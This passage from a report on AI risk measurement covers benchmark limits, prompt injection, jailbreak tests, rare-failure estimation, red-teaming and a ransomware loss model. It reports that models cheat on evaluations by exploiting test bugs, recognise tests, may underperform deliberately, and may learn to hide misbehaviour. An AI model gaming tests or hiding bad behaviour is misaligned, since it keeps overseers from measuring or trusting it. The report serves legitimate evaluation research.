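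The multiplication assumes that real requests are as difficult to handle as those in the benchmark. This may be roughly true for people who come across a harmful answer by accident, but not for attackers. If a model refuses 99.4% of 1,000 malicious prompts, an attacker who finds one of the six that work can use it repeatedly. Cox made the same objection to average vulnerability.

Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The researchers estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, because they assumed that 59% of these teenagers use OpenAI's chatbot and 3% use Anthropic's. This figure largely reflects popularity, so it is of little use to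 a parent choosing between the two, but it could help a health ministry decide which developer to contact first. The 12.5% is also uncertain, because another AI model graded the responses, and it agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of the 30 the researchers checked.

Most of their other recommendations would make the limits of benchmarks clearer. Only 34% of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues want designers to do this routinely and to record the exact version of every model and prompt. They also want designers to add safety margins, as engineers do, when using test results to estimate risk in real use. They do not show how large the margins should be, but propose basing them on experts' judgement or on how much risk people in the field will tolerate.

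### "No Security Meter for AI"

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), which researches the security of AI, doubts that any benchmark could measure it. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) treats security as a property of a whole system. If the haulage company's model can only read bookings, an instruction hidden in an email might expose customers' data but could not cancel a delivery. If the same model can also change bookings without asking the staff, the attack could stop the lorries, so the risk is different even though the model's score is the same.

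BIML (2026) also criticised people who confuse being good at security tasks with being secure when it announced the paper. A model could be excellent at finding flaws in other companies' software and still obey the hidden instruction. Gary McGraw, one of the paper's four authors, compares benchmark scores to the penetration tests of the late 1990s. He calls such a test a "badness-ometer" because it can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure.

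BIML proposes assessing how AI systems are built instead. Over thirty years, software companies moved from testing finished programs by attacking them to reviewing their code and design, and then to standards such as the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which describes the security practices that companies follow. BIML expects something similar to work for AI. For now, it recommends checking where training data come from and whether anyone has tampered with them, because the data determine how a model behaves. It would use benchmarks only to compare models on specific tasks.

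Khlaaf had already given a reason to doubt that this approach would transfer. Good engineering practice makes ordinary software more reliable because programmers decide what the software does. The design of a machine learning model determines how it learns, but not what it learns, so a developer could apply every good practice and still produce a model that follows hidden instructions. She adds that several techniques for building confidence in software, such as mathematical proofs about the code, have no developed equivalent for models. BIML's advice about training data partly addresses this problem, and Khlaaf also wants assurance to cover the data. But nobody can yet predict from a training set how a model will respond to a new attack.

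There is also little evidence that particular practices work. BIML wants researchers to identify the assurance activities that reliably reduce risk, which implies that researchers don't yet know which ones do. Finding out would take measurement, as it would for regulators' lists of good practice.

BIML's claim that benchmarks don't work is also too broad, since BIML itself recommends them for comparing models. Some of the faults can be fixed. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests how models respond to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past guardrails. It has explicit, published scoring criteria, an automatic scorer that was compared with human judgements, and records that let others repeat the experiments. It also argues that benchmark results should be falsifiable, and that some scores make sense only alongside the model's rate of unsafe answers without a jailbreak.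 For example, if jailbreaks raise one model's rate from 2% to 12% and another's from 20% to 30%, both rise by ten points, but the second model was already much worse.

A benchmark like this can support the claim that one model resists a particular set of jailbreaks better than another. It can't show whether the haulage company's booking system is secure, so BIML's main point still holds. Khlaaf recommends assessing a model separately for each use and describing the conditions in which it is supposed to work. She compares this to self-driving cars, because a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. The company could follow her advice by testing its own installation with realistic emails and the permissions the model will have. The result would be more relevant to the company than a public benchmark score, though it would apply to fewer companies.

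### When the model exploits the scoring

An AI model, unlike a rope being tested for strength, can behave in ways that spoil the test. The IT manager did something similar by lowering the number of unfixed flaws without making the booking server safer. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to get near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents without solving a single task, though repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks to under 10% on four of them.

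This can happen in important evaluations too. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. That length is the model's 50% time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it is not how long the model can keep running.

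GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. METR calls this cheating, and detected it more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR then had to decide how to count the attempts that involved cheating.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three within the rules, fails two and cheats on five. The table shows its success rate under each way of counting, next to METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

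| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 3 of 5 (60%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 8 of 10 (80%) | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Nobody knows whether the model in the example could have solved the five tasks without cheating. If it could have solved none of them, its true ability is 30%, and if it could have solved them all, it is 80%. Discarding them gives 60%, which is right only if the model would have solved the same share of them as it did of the other tasks. But a model may cheat mostly on tasks it finds too hard, in which case 60% is too high. Discarding also removed all of METR's data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

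METR normally counts cheating as failure. This rule is sensible for measuring how much permitted work the model will do, but it could badly underestimate what the model is able to do. The figure of 270 hours has another problem, because it depends on extending the trend far beyond the longest task. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day.

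Running the same test more often would narrow the intervals, but METR would still not know which row to use. Closing the loopholes might resolve this, because the model would then have to solve the tasks or fail. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so another tester could get different results from the same model.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks, and could not fully automate AI research. As with the haulage company's cheaper security product, a very uncertain estimate can be enough for some decisions. But METR based this judgement on the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI, as well as the time horizon.

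OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Benchmarks as targets of attack

Cheating is especially hard to prevent in tests of hacking ability. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model good enough to find flaws in a target program may also find flaws in the software that runs the test. If the flaws in the test software are easier to find, the model can get a high score without finding any in the target. The paper concludes that the test environment must be more secure than the target, and that testers should not rely on the model to follow the rules.

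They propose keeping the answers out of the model's reach and hiding random markers in places that an honest solver has no reason to look. If a marker appears in the model's work, testers should reject the score. They also suggest paying for an attack on the benchmark. For example, if an AI agent told to cheat cannot do so with $10,000 of computing, but agents can solve the tasks for less, a good score probably reflects real ability. This estimates the cost of breaking the test, which is close to the goal Vassilev set for guardrails. That cost may fall when a better model appears, so testers would have to repeat the attack.

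Security benchmarks also go out of date. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that researchers used datasets of network attacks from the 1990s for over a decade, although the datasets had become obsolete within two years. An old benchmark can also become too easy. If developers have fixed the flaws it tests for and published explanations, a newer model may have learned the answers in training, which would raise its score even if it is no better at finding new flaws. This is the same non-stationarity that makes old attack records misleading.

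They recommend updating the tasks regularly, as statisticians update the basket of goods in a consumer price index. But if the tasks change, a lower score could mean a weaker model or a harder test. They suggest keeping some tasks fixed for comparison and adding others based on recently disclosed flaws. The fixed tasks would still gradually leak into training data, so the comparisons would become less reliable over time.

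Even a secure and current benchmark can produce different results between runs, because models choose their actions partly at random. An average can hide an occasional dangerous failure, so Abdelnabi and colleagues want testers to repeat each task and report the worst results too. They also want testers to monitor what the agent does, since an agent may crash a faulty program it wrote itself and get credit for finding a flaw in the target. Their article proposes these measures but does not test how well they work together.

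### When the model recognises the test

A model can also distort a result without breaking anything if it recognises that it is in a test. It may behave better than it would in ordinary use or, if a high score would lead to restrictions, perform worse than it could. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite a case in which agents looking for obscure information online worked out that they were being tested and searched for the benchmark's specification. METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither observation shows how much recognising a test changed the models' other behaviour. To measure that, testers would need to compare how the models behave when they recognise a test with how they behave in situations they believe are real.

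This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents itself, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR says it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A quiet year at the haulage company is ambiguous in a similar way. But burglars do not usually learn from the company's alarm tests, while a developer who keeps training a model until it passes its tests may be teaching it to hide bad behaviour.

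METR thinks that outsiders cannot rule this out by testing a finished model before its release, and that they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. BIML similarly wants more research that looks inside models instead of only probing them from outside.

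## How much does a clean test say about rare or provoked failures of an AI model?

Suppose the haulage company tests its model on 1,000 customer emails before connecting it to the booking system. The model handles every one correctly and does not detect the test, so the result is genuine. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. At a rate of 0.3%, the company would have 150 mishandled bookings a year if it received 50,000 emails, and the developer's customers would have 30,000 failures if they used the model ten million times.

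The true figure may be far lower, and it depends on what counts as a failure. In the same paper, the gap between models changed when the researchers used a broader definition of failure.

### Tests that resemble real use

The 0.3% applies only to emails like the ones in the test. If all 1,000 test emails were in English and some of the company's customers write in Polish, the model could mishandle every Polish email, which might be 10% of the total.

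Public benchmark prompts differ from ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The difference is partly deliberate, because the designers want to imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether the prompts resemble them.

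A developer with access to real conversations can forecast failures better. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI's researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model write a replacement. They count the failures to make a forecast, which they check against real use after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that they used about 1.3 million conversations and four models, and that they finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at how it behaved in use. According to the forum post on the study, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for types of failure whose frequency changed by at least half. A forecast from deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

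Predicting whether a rate will rise is easier than predicting the rate itself, but most cyber risk models lack this kind of check against later events. The method works least well when a model uses tools, because researchers then have to reproduce the files and services it would act on. The haulage company's model is one of these harder cases because it changes bookings.

Replaying conversations also lets a developer run far more tests. If a model completed 1.3 million tests without a failure, the upper bound on failures in ten million similar uses would fall from 30,000 to about 23. That bound may be low enough for rude answers, but not for failures that could kill people.

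### What a clean result is worth

Kaur's paper offers a way to calculate how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model is either unsafe, with a failure rate of p, or acceptable, with a lower rate of r × p. In most of Kaur's examples r is 0.5, so the acceptable model fails half as often. The chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n for the unsafe model and (1 − rp)^n for the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives

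Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

where Λ is the number by which a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe. If Λ is 0.1, those odds fall tenfold. If it is close to 1, the test has told the developer almost nothing.

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the developer initially thinks the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, a clean result on AdvBench has these effects:

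| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Λ | Chance that the model is unsafe after the test | Clean tests needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 6.8% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 43.5% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 49.3% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

If an unsafe model fails 1% of the time, the clean result is strong evidence of safety, because such a model would probably have failed about five times. If it fails only 0.01% of the time, both it and the safer model would almost certainly have passed. Comparing the unsafe model with one that never fails would only halve the number of tests needed to tell them apart.

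For small p, the developer needs about −ln(τ) / (p(1 − r)) clean tests, where τ is the value of Λ she wants to reach. Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the model is equally likely to be either before testing, τ should be 0.01. Reaching that value takes 915 clean tests at a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

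The formula can be rearranged to give the lowest failure rate that a developer can test for with a given number of tests. With at most 100,000 tests, a developer can cut the odds tenfold only for rates above about 1 in 22,000. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are informative above such a limit, and that below it developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks. The largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100 prompts, which is more than enough to test for a failure rate of 1% but far too few for 0.01%.

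Kaur also correctly reports that, if an unsafe model fails 1% of the time, a clean result on AdvBench is stronger evidence than a single failure. Both results count in the model's favour, because an unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 tests and an acceptable one between two and three times. If the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%, a single failure counts against the model.

The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and the answers depend on failure rates that the paper assumes because developers have published few estimates. The formula also treats every test as independent, but many benchmarks contain variations on a few templates. If prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 153 independent ones. These limits mostly make a clean result weaker evidence than the table suggests. However,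 Kaur accepts that a cleverer way of searching for failures could move the boundary in the other direction.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

There are ways to estimate how often failures happen besides counting them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a failure is very rare, the average of a small sample is nearly always zero, whether the failure's probability is one in ten billion or far smaller. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) likewise write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". They mention the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model tried to get round an automatic reviewer in 0.0% of samples.

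One way to estimate how often a rare failure occurs is to make it more common and then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models internally so that they gave harmful answers more often. Suppose the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original model gives it 0.002% of the time. The researchers can calculate both probabilities from the models, so they count each appearance of the answer as 1/10,000 of a failure. Statisticians call this importance sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. That comparison cannot confirm their much lower estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

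Reichherzer and colleagues studied failures that developers have tried to train out of a model. Their method, ALE, compares the model before and after that training, reverses and exaggerates the change until the failure is common, and then extrapolates back to estimate how often the real model fails. In one example, a small model writes code to check a password-like token, and sometimes chooses a method whose running time could reveal the secret. Two thousand attempts usually produced no failures either before or after the training, so a test of that size could not show whether the training had helped. Counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand attempts. ALE needed about a thousand graded attempts, plus a preliminary scan that took little compute, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

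Both methods need access to a model's internal probabilities, which developers have but most outside testers do not. They can also miss a failure that the altered model rarely produces. When Reichherzer and colleagues tested longer pieces of code, which could go wrong in several ways, importance sampling sometimes gave estimates that were far off.

Outsiders can estimate the probability of a rare event with RareTrap, a method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues present in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). It breaks the rare event into several more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces an answer of over 1,000 words, and one in ten of those produces over 5,000, then one prompt in a hundred produces over 5,000. At each stage, the method searches near the prompts that have already produced long answers. Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of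 extremely long answers this way with as few as 200 queries. But a failure probability depends on the set of inputs as well as the model. They generated their prompts mathematically, and they warn that the results do not show how often such answers occur in real use.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that had not yet happened. A model can answer the same prompt safely one time and harmfully another, so they estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each test prompt. This estimate can be informative even if no harmful answer has appeared. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of prompts.

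The method gives each prompt a score of −ln(−ln p), where p is its probability of a harmful answer. If S is the share of prompts with a higher score, the researchers assume that the worst prompts follow a straight line:

ln S = a × score + b

They find a and b from the ten highest scores and extend the line to prompts they have not tested. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. Suppose the highest probability is 10^−4 among 100 prompts and 10^−3 among 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a quarter:

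| Number of prompts | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−4 (0.01%) | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^−3 (0.1%) | Test |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.25 (0.6%) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.69 (2.1%) | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−1.27 (5.4%) | Forecast |

A small change in the test results can change the forecast a lot. If the highest probability among the 1,000 prompts had been 0.2%, the forecast for a million prompts would be about 15%.

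Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models. They forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from a sample of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of several thousand on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, so the average error was less than two percentage points. The method underestimated the probability, the worse error in a safety test, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a lognormal curve fitted to all the prompts.

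These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, because the researchers had to test the larger set too in order to check them. Both sets also came from the same source. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion uses would have to forecast over a millionfold increase, a thousand times larger than the researchers' maximum, and for prompts from people she doesn't know.

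Later tests have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues made a related forecast using their own estimates and found it reliable. But they made the forecast from a random 30% of 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions and checked it on the other 70%. The set used for checking was little more than twice as large as the test set, and nearly every question appeared in both.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, ran a harder test with real messages that a filter had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

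They traced such errors to three causes. Ten scores are a small sample, so chance alone moves the line, usually upwards. The tail may also be heavier than the method assumes, so that the worst prompts lie above the line. And the test may lack a rare kind of prompt. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random sample of 44 prompts would have about a 13% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 891 would have a 94% chance. No line fitted to the ordinary prompts could have predicted what the attacks would do. An estimate of the largest possible data breach has the same problem if it is based on a list that does not yet include Yahoo's.

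Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures do follow the line, rather than changing the forecast. This reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, though only on small models and on kinds of task similar to those used in training. They acknowledge that a model trained this way could improve its score without becoming safer.

### When somebody is looking for the failure

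All these methods estimate how often a model fails when nobody is learning from its answers. An attacker tries one input, sees what happens and uses the result to choose the next. He cares about how the model responds to the most effective input he can find (the worst case), rather than to the inputs people usually send (the average case).

A model that rarely fails on ordinary inputs can still fail consistently when attacked. Suppose one model mishandles one email in 10,000 at random, and another mishandles only emails that contain an odd phrase no honest customer would write. The second is safer for the company until an attacker finds the phrase, after which every attack that uses it works. Testing the second model on a million ordinary emails would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

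An attacker who cannot find such a phrase may still succeed by trying repeatedly. A thousand tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, which would give an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. More generally, a clean series of tests of any length cannot rule out that an attacker would probably succeed within the same number of attempts, if the attacker can retry freely and needs only one success.

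Angell and colleagues measured how much retrying matters by giving five models 313 undisguised harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once. When it answered each 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For another small model, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. Harmless-looking rewording also changed the probability of a harmful answer, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. These were small models without extra filters, so the figures may not apply to the best current ones, but they show that testing one answer per prompt can miss most of the requests that would produce a harmful answer after enough tries.

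Developers therefore also hire red teams to search for failures as an attacker would. Eshra and colleagues point out that this kind of search doesn't measure the probability of failure. If a red team finds ten failures, the developer knows they exist but not how often customers will encounter them.

Kaur extends the formula to a red team that finds nothing by replacing the two failure rates with the team's chances of success against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. In Kaur's illustration, if these chances are 90% and 10%, a campaign that finds nothing lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If they are 90% and 85%, it lowers the chance only to 40%, because the team usually succeeds against acceptable models too. To estimate the real chances, a developer would need to try the red team on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable, and few developers publish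 such results. The developer also has to count the whole campaign as one test, even if the team sends hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depends on what the team learned from earlier ones.

### The "bubble" of risk

Attackers may also be able to change the model. Most tests of AI agents that solve hacking exercises take the agent as it is and allow it a fixed number of attempts. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much better such an agent would become if an attacker could retry, give it more time or adapt it to the work, without help from outside experts or a stronger model.

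With eight hours on one high-end AI chip, an agent's success rate on one set of exercises rose by more than 40% relative to where it started. Wei, in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, puts the cost at under $36 and compares the range of abilities an attacker can cheaply reach to a bubble around the model. A static test measures only the centre of that bubble, which is the model's ability before an attacker improves it.

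Cyberattacks suit this kind of improvement because the attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked. But how many attempts he gets depends on the target. An attacker who has stolen an encrypted file can try to open it as often as he likes on his own computer, while the haulage company's server might lock him out after a few wrong passwords. The researchers therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately.

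The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The estimate comes from one openly available model and 36 exercises from a competition for secondary-school students, and newer models may have more or less room to improve. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can also prevent some changes and limit retries. Still, the study is good evidence that a static score can be too low, because even a very small budget raised it.

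### Reporting the attacker's effort

If there is no single success rate, testers can report how success grows with the attacker's budget. Wei and colleagues do this with computing time. For example, a tester might report that an agent solves 40% of a set of tasks for $5, 55% for $50 and 60% for $500. The same approach works for safeguards, where testers would report the cheapest bypass that a red team could find.

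This has a clear advantage over a failure rate, because the tester does not have to guess which inputs an attacker will choose. It also fits the evidence that many criminals avoid unnecessary work. If getting past a safeguard costs $5,000 and a successful attack on the haulage company would bring in $500, most gangs would probably choose another target.

But $5,000 is only the lowest price the testers found. A better attacker might do it for $50, so the figure is an upper limit on the attacker's cost, and a defender who wants a guarantee needs a lower limit. Penetration testing has the same problem, because a tester can run out of ideas before finding the cheapest attack.

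The cost per victim may also be much lower than the cost of the first attack. If 1,000 companies use the same model and the same trick works on all of them, the $5,000 comes to $5 per company, and the attack becomes very profitable. If the attacker publishes the trick, the next attacker pays almost nothing to use it.

Computing time doesn't account for an attacker's skill, patience or risk of arrest. Wei calls it an "imperfect, but convenient" measure. It probably works best for attacks that a machine can carry out alone, and worst for those that a few experts spend months preparing. A state that wanted to stop military deliveries might not care whether the attack cost $5,000 or $5 million.

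Knowing how much effort an attack takes doesn't give its probability either. To get from the $5,000 figure to an expected number of attacks a year, the haulage company would need to know how many people would be willing to spend that much, what they would gain, and whether they had an easier target. Making one route more expensive may only send an attacker to another, as in the example of the attacker with two systems to choose from.

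## Can the risk that AI adds to cyberattacks be calculated?

To calculate how much AI adds to cyber losses, an analyst needs to know the cost of getting past a safeguard and to estimate how many attackers would use the AI, how often, against which targets and with what damage. SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to do this for nine kinds of attack, one of which closely resembles the ransomware attack that worries the haulage company.

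### Why a capability score is not a risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that testing a model's hacking ability gives only part of the information needed to estimate how often attackers will use it. Practical obstacles may stop them, and some abilities do far more damage than others. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output.

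Suppose one AI model can break into well-defended servers, but only 200 vetted security testers can use it. Another writes slightly better scam emails, and every criminal gang has it. The first model would score higher on a hacking benchmark, but the second would probably cause larger losses.

Several small increases can also multiply into a large one. If AI led to 20% more gangs, 20% more attempts per gang, a 20% better chance of success and 20% more damage per attack, losses would roughly double, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.07. But a good defence can cancel a large improvement in attackers' abilities. A model that exploits the flaw in the haulage company's remote-access software in seconds gives a gang no advantage there once the company has installed the fix.

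### Thresholds in words

AI developers mostly decide what precautions to take by comparing a model with written descriptions of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's framework describes two levels of hacking ability. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

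On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the Critical level. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, the company called Astra its first Critical model. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

A developer can act quickly on a description in words, since writing one requires no data on attackers or losses. But an insurer that read the announcement would not know whether to expect 1% or 100% more ransomware losses, or how much the restrictions would help. Someone also has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" target is.

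*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds that developers have published. Most describe what a model can do, but Meta starts from outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams. One of the start-up Magic's thresholds is a tenfold fall in what it costs a malicious expert to discover a new flaw or break critical infrastructure. Testers could in principle measure that fall, but they would still have to estimate how many more attacks it would cause. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many thresholds rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have weak links to evidence.

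### A baseline without AI

SaferAI's method starts with a specific scenario, as FAIR does. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) combined types of attacker, target and method, then removed combinations that were unrealistic or too similar. The nine remaining scenarios range from an amateur sending fake invoices to a leading state stealing weapons designs.

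In the scenario that Murray and colleagues publish in most detail, a gang of about ten people attacks a firm with 75 to 250 staff and revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The gang gets in through a flaw in an internet-facing system, copies the firm's data and encrypts its files. The researchers say such gangs especially target firms that depend on IT to operate, and they mention logistics, so the victim could easily be the haulage company.

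The second step is to break the risk into factors:

expected annual loss = gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × loss per successful attack

The third step is to estimate each factor in a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers started with about 700 ransomware affiliates, criminals who use a larger group's malicious software and share the ransom with it. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs, and that 40% of those gangs attacked firms of this size. They then estimated that 40% of the remaining gangs both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through a software flaw. That left about ten gangs, with a plausible range from one to 40.

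The model uses 200 attempts per gang each year, a figure chosen after comparing three calculations. A gang of ten could probably manage about 150, records of past successes suggested 350, and a gang that wanted one ransom a month would need 400. The figure of 350 is doubtful because most of the records count victims per affiliate, and the calculation treats an affiliate as one person, though elsewhere in the model an affiliate is a whole gang. If the records refer to whole gangs, they imply about 35 attempts.

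To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. In this scenario, an attack has nine steps that might fail, and the gang has to succeed at all of them. Murray and colleagues estimated the chance of success at each step, assuming the previous step succeeded. For example, they gave the gang a 65% chance of moving from the first computer to others and an 80% chance of encrypting the files. Multiplying all nine chances gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds.

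Multiplying nine estimates can turn a small error shared by all of them into a large one. A 6.4% chance of completing nine steps corresponds to an average of about 74% per step. If the true average were 81%, the attack would succeed 15% of the time. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out, but not if the experts all underestimated gangs.

The loss per successful attack is about $815,000, made up of $650,000 in recovery costs and the expected ransom. The expected ransom is based on a 30% chance that the victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The researchers estimated that average by multiplying a typical payment of $106,000 by about five, because the mean demand in an earlier survey was about five times the median. A small number of very large demands therefore has a large effect on the estimated average payment.

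The baseline is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year across all the firms that such gangs attack. The gangs would succeed 128 times a year, so if a million firms were equally likely victims, each would have about a one in 8,000 chance of falling victim to this kind of attack each year.

Murray and colleagues also compared the ransoms in their model with outside data. Scaled up to all ransomware affiliates, the model gives about $600 million in ransoms a year, while the data company Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. With 35 attempts per gang instead of 200, the model would give only about $105 million. The comparison makes the higher figure more believable, but it does not test the recovery cost estimates, which make up most of the loss.

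### Asking experts what AI changes

The fourth step is to choose indicators of AI's ability. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid the people who found them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and measured a model's ability by the hardest task it could solve.

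The fifth step is to ask experts how each factor would change if gangs had AI at a given level. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and estimated again. This method, in which experts revise their estimates after hearing one another's reasons, is called a Delphi study.

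With ten factors and five levels of ability, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. This was too much work to repeat for all nine scenarios, so the researchers also created five simulated experts by giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of different specialists to imitate. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In the final step, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' ranges, as in FAIR. The table below instead multiplies the simulated experts' most likely values, which makes them easier to compare with the baseline:

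| | Without AI | With AI of late 2025 | With AI that can solve every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected annual loss | $102 million | $260 million | $590 million |

These totals are very uncertain. The simulation's 90% range is $9 million to $1.7 billion with the AI of late 2025, and $30 million to $2.9 billion with AI that can solve every task. The two ranges largely overlap. The most common simulated result with the AI of late 2025 is $103 million. Its closeness to the baseline of $102 million doesn't show that AI added nothing, because the baseline comes from simple multiplication, and the peak of a skewed simulation is usually lower than a figure calculated that way.

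### How far to trust the experts

Human experts, who estimated only this scenario, expected AI to add much more risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The two groups' estimates of the chances of success differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower.

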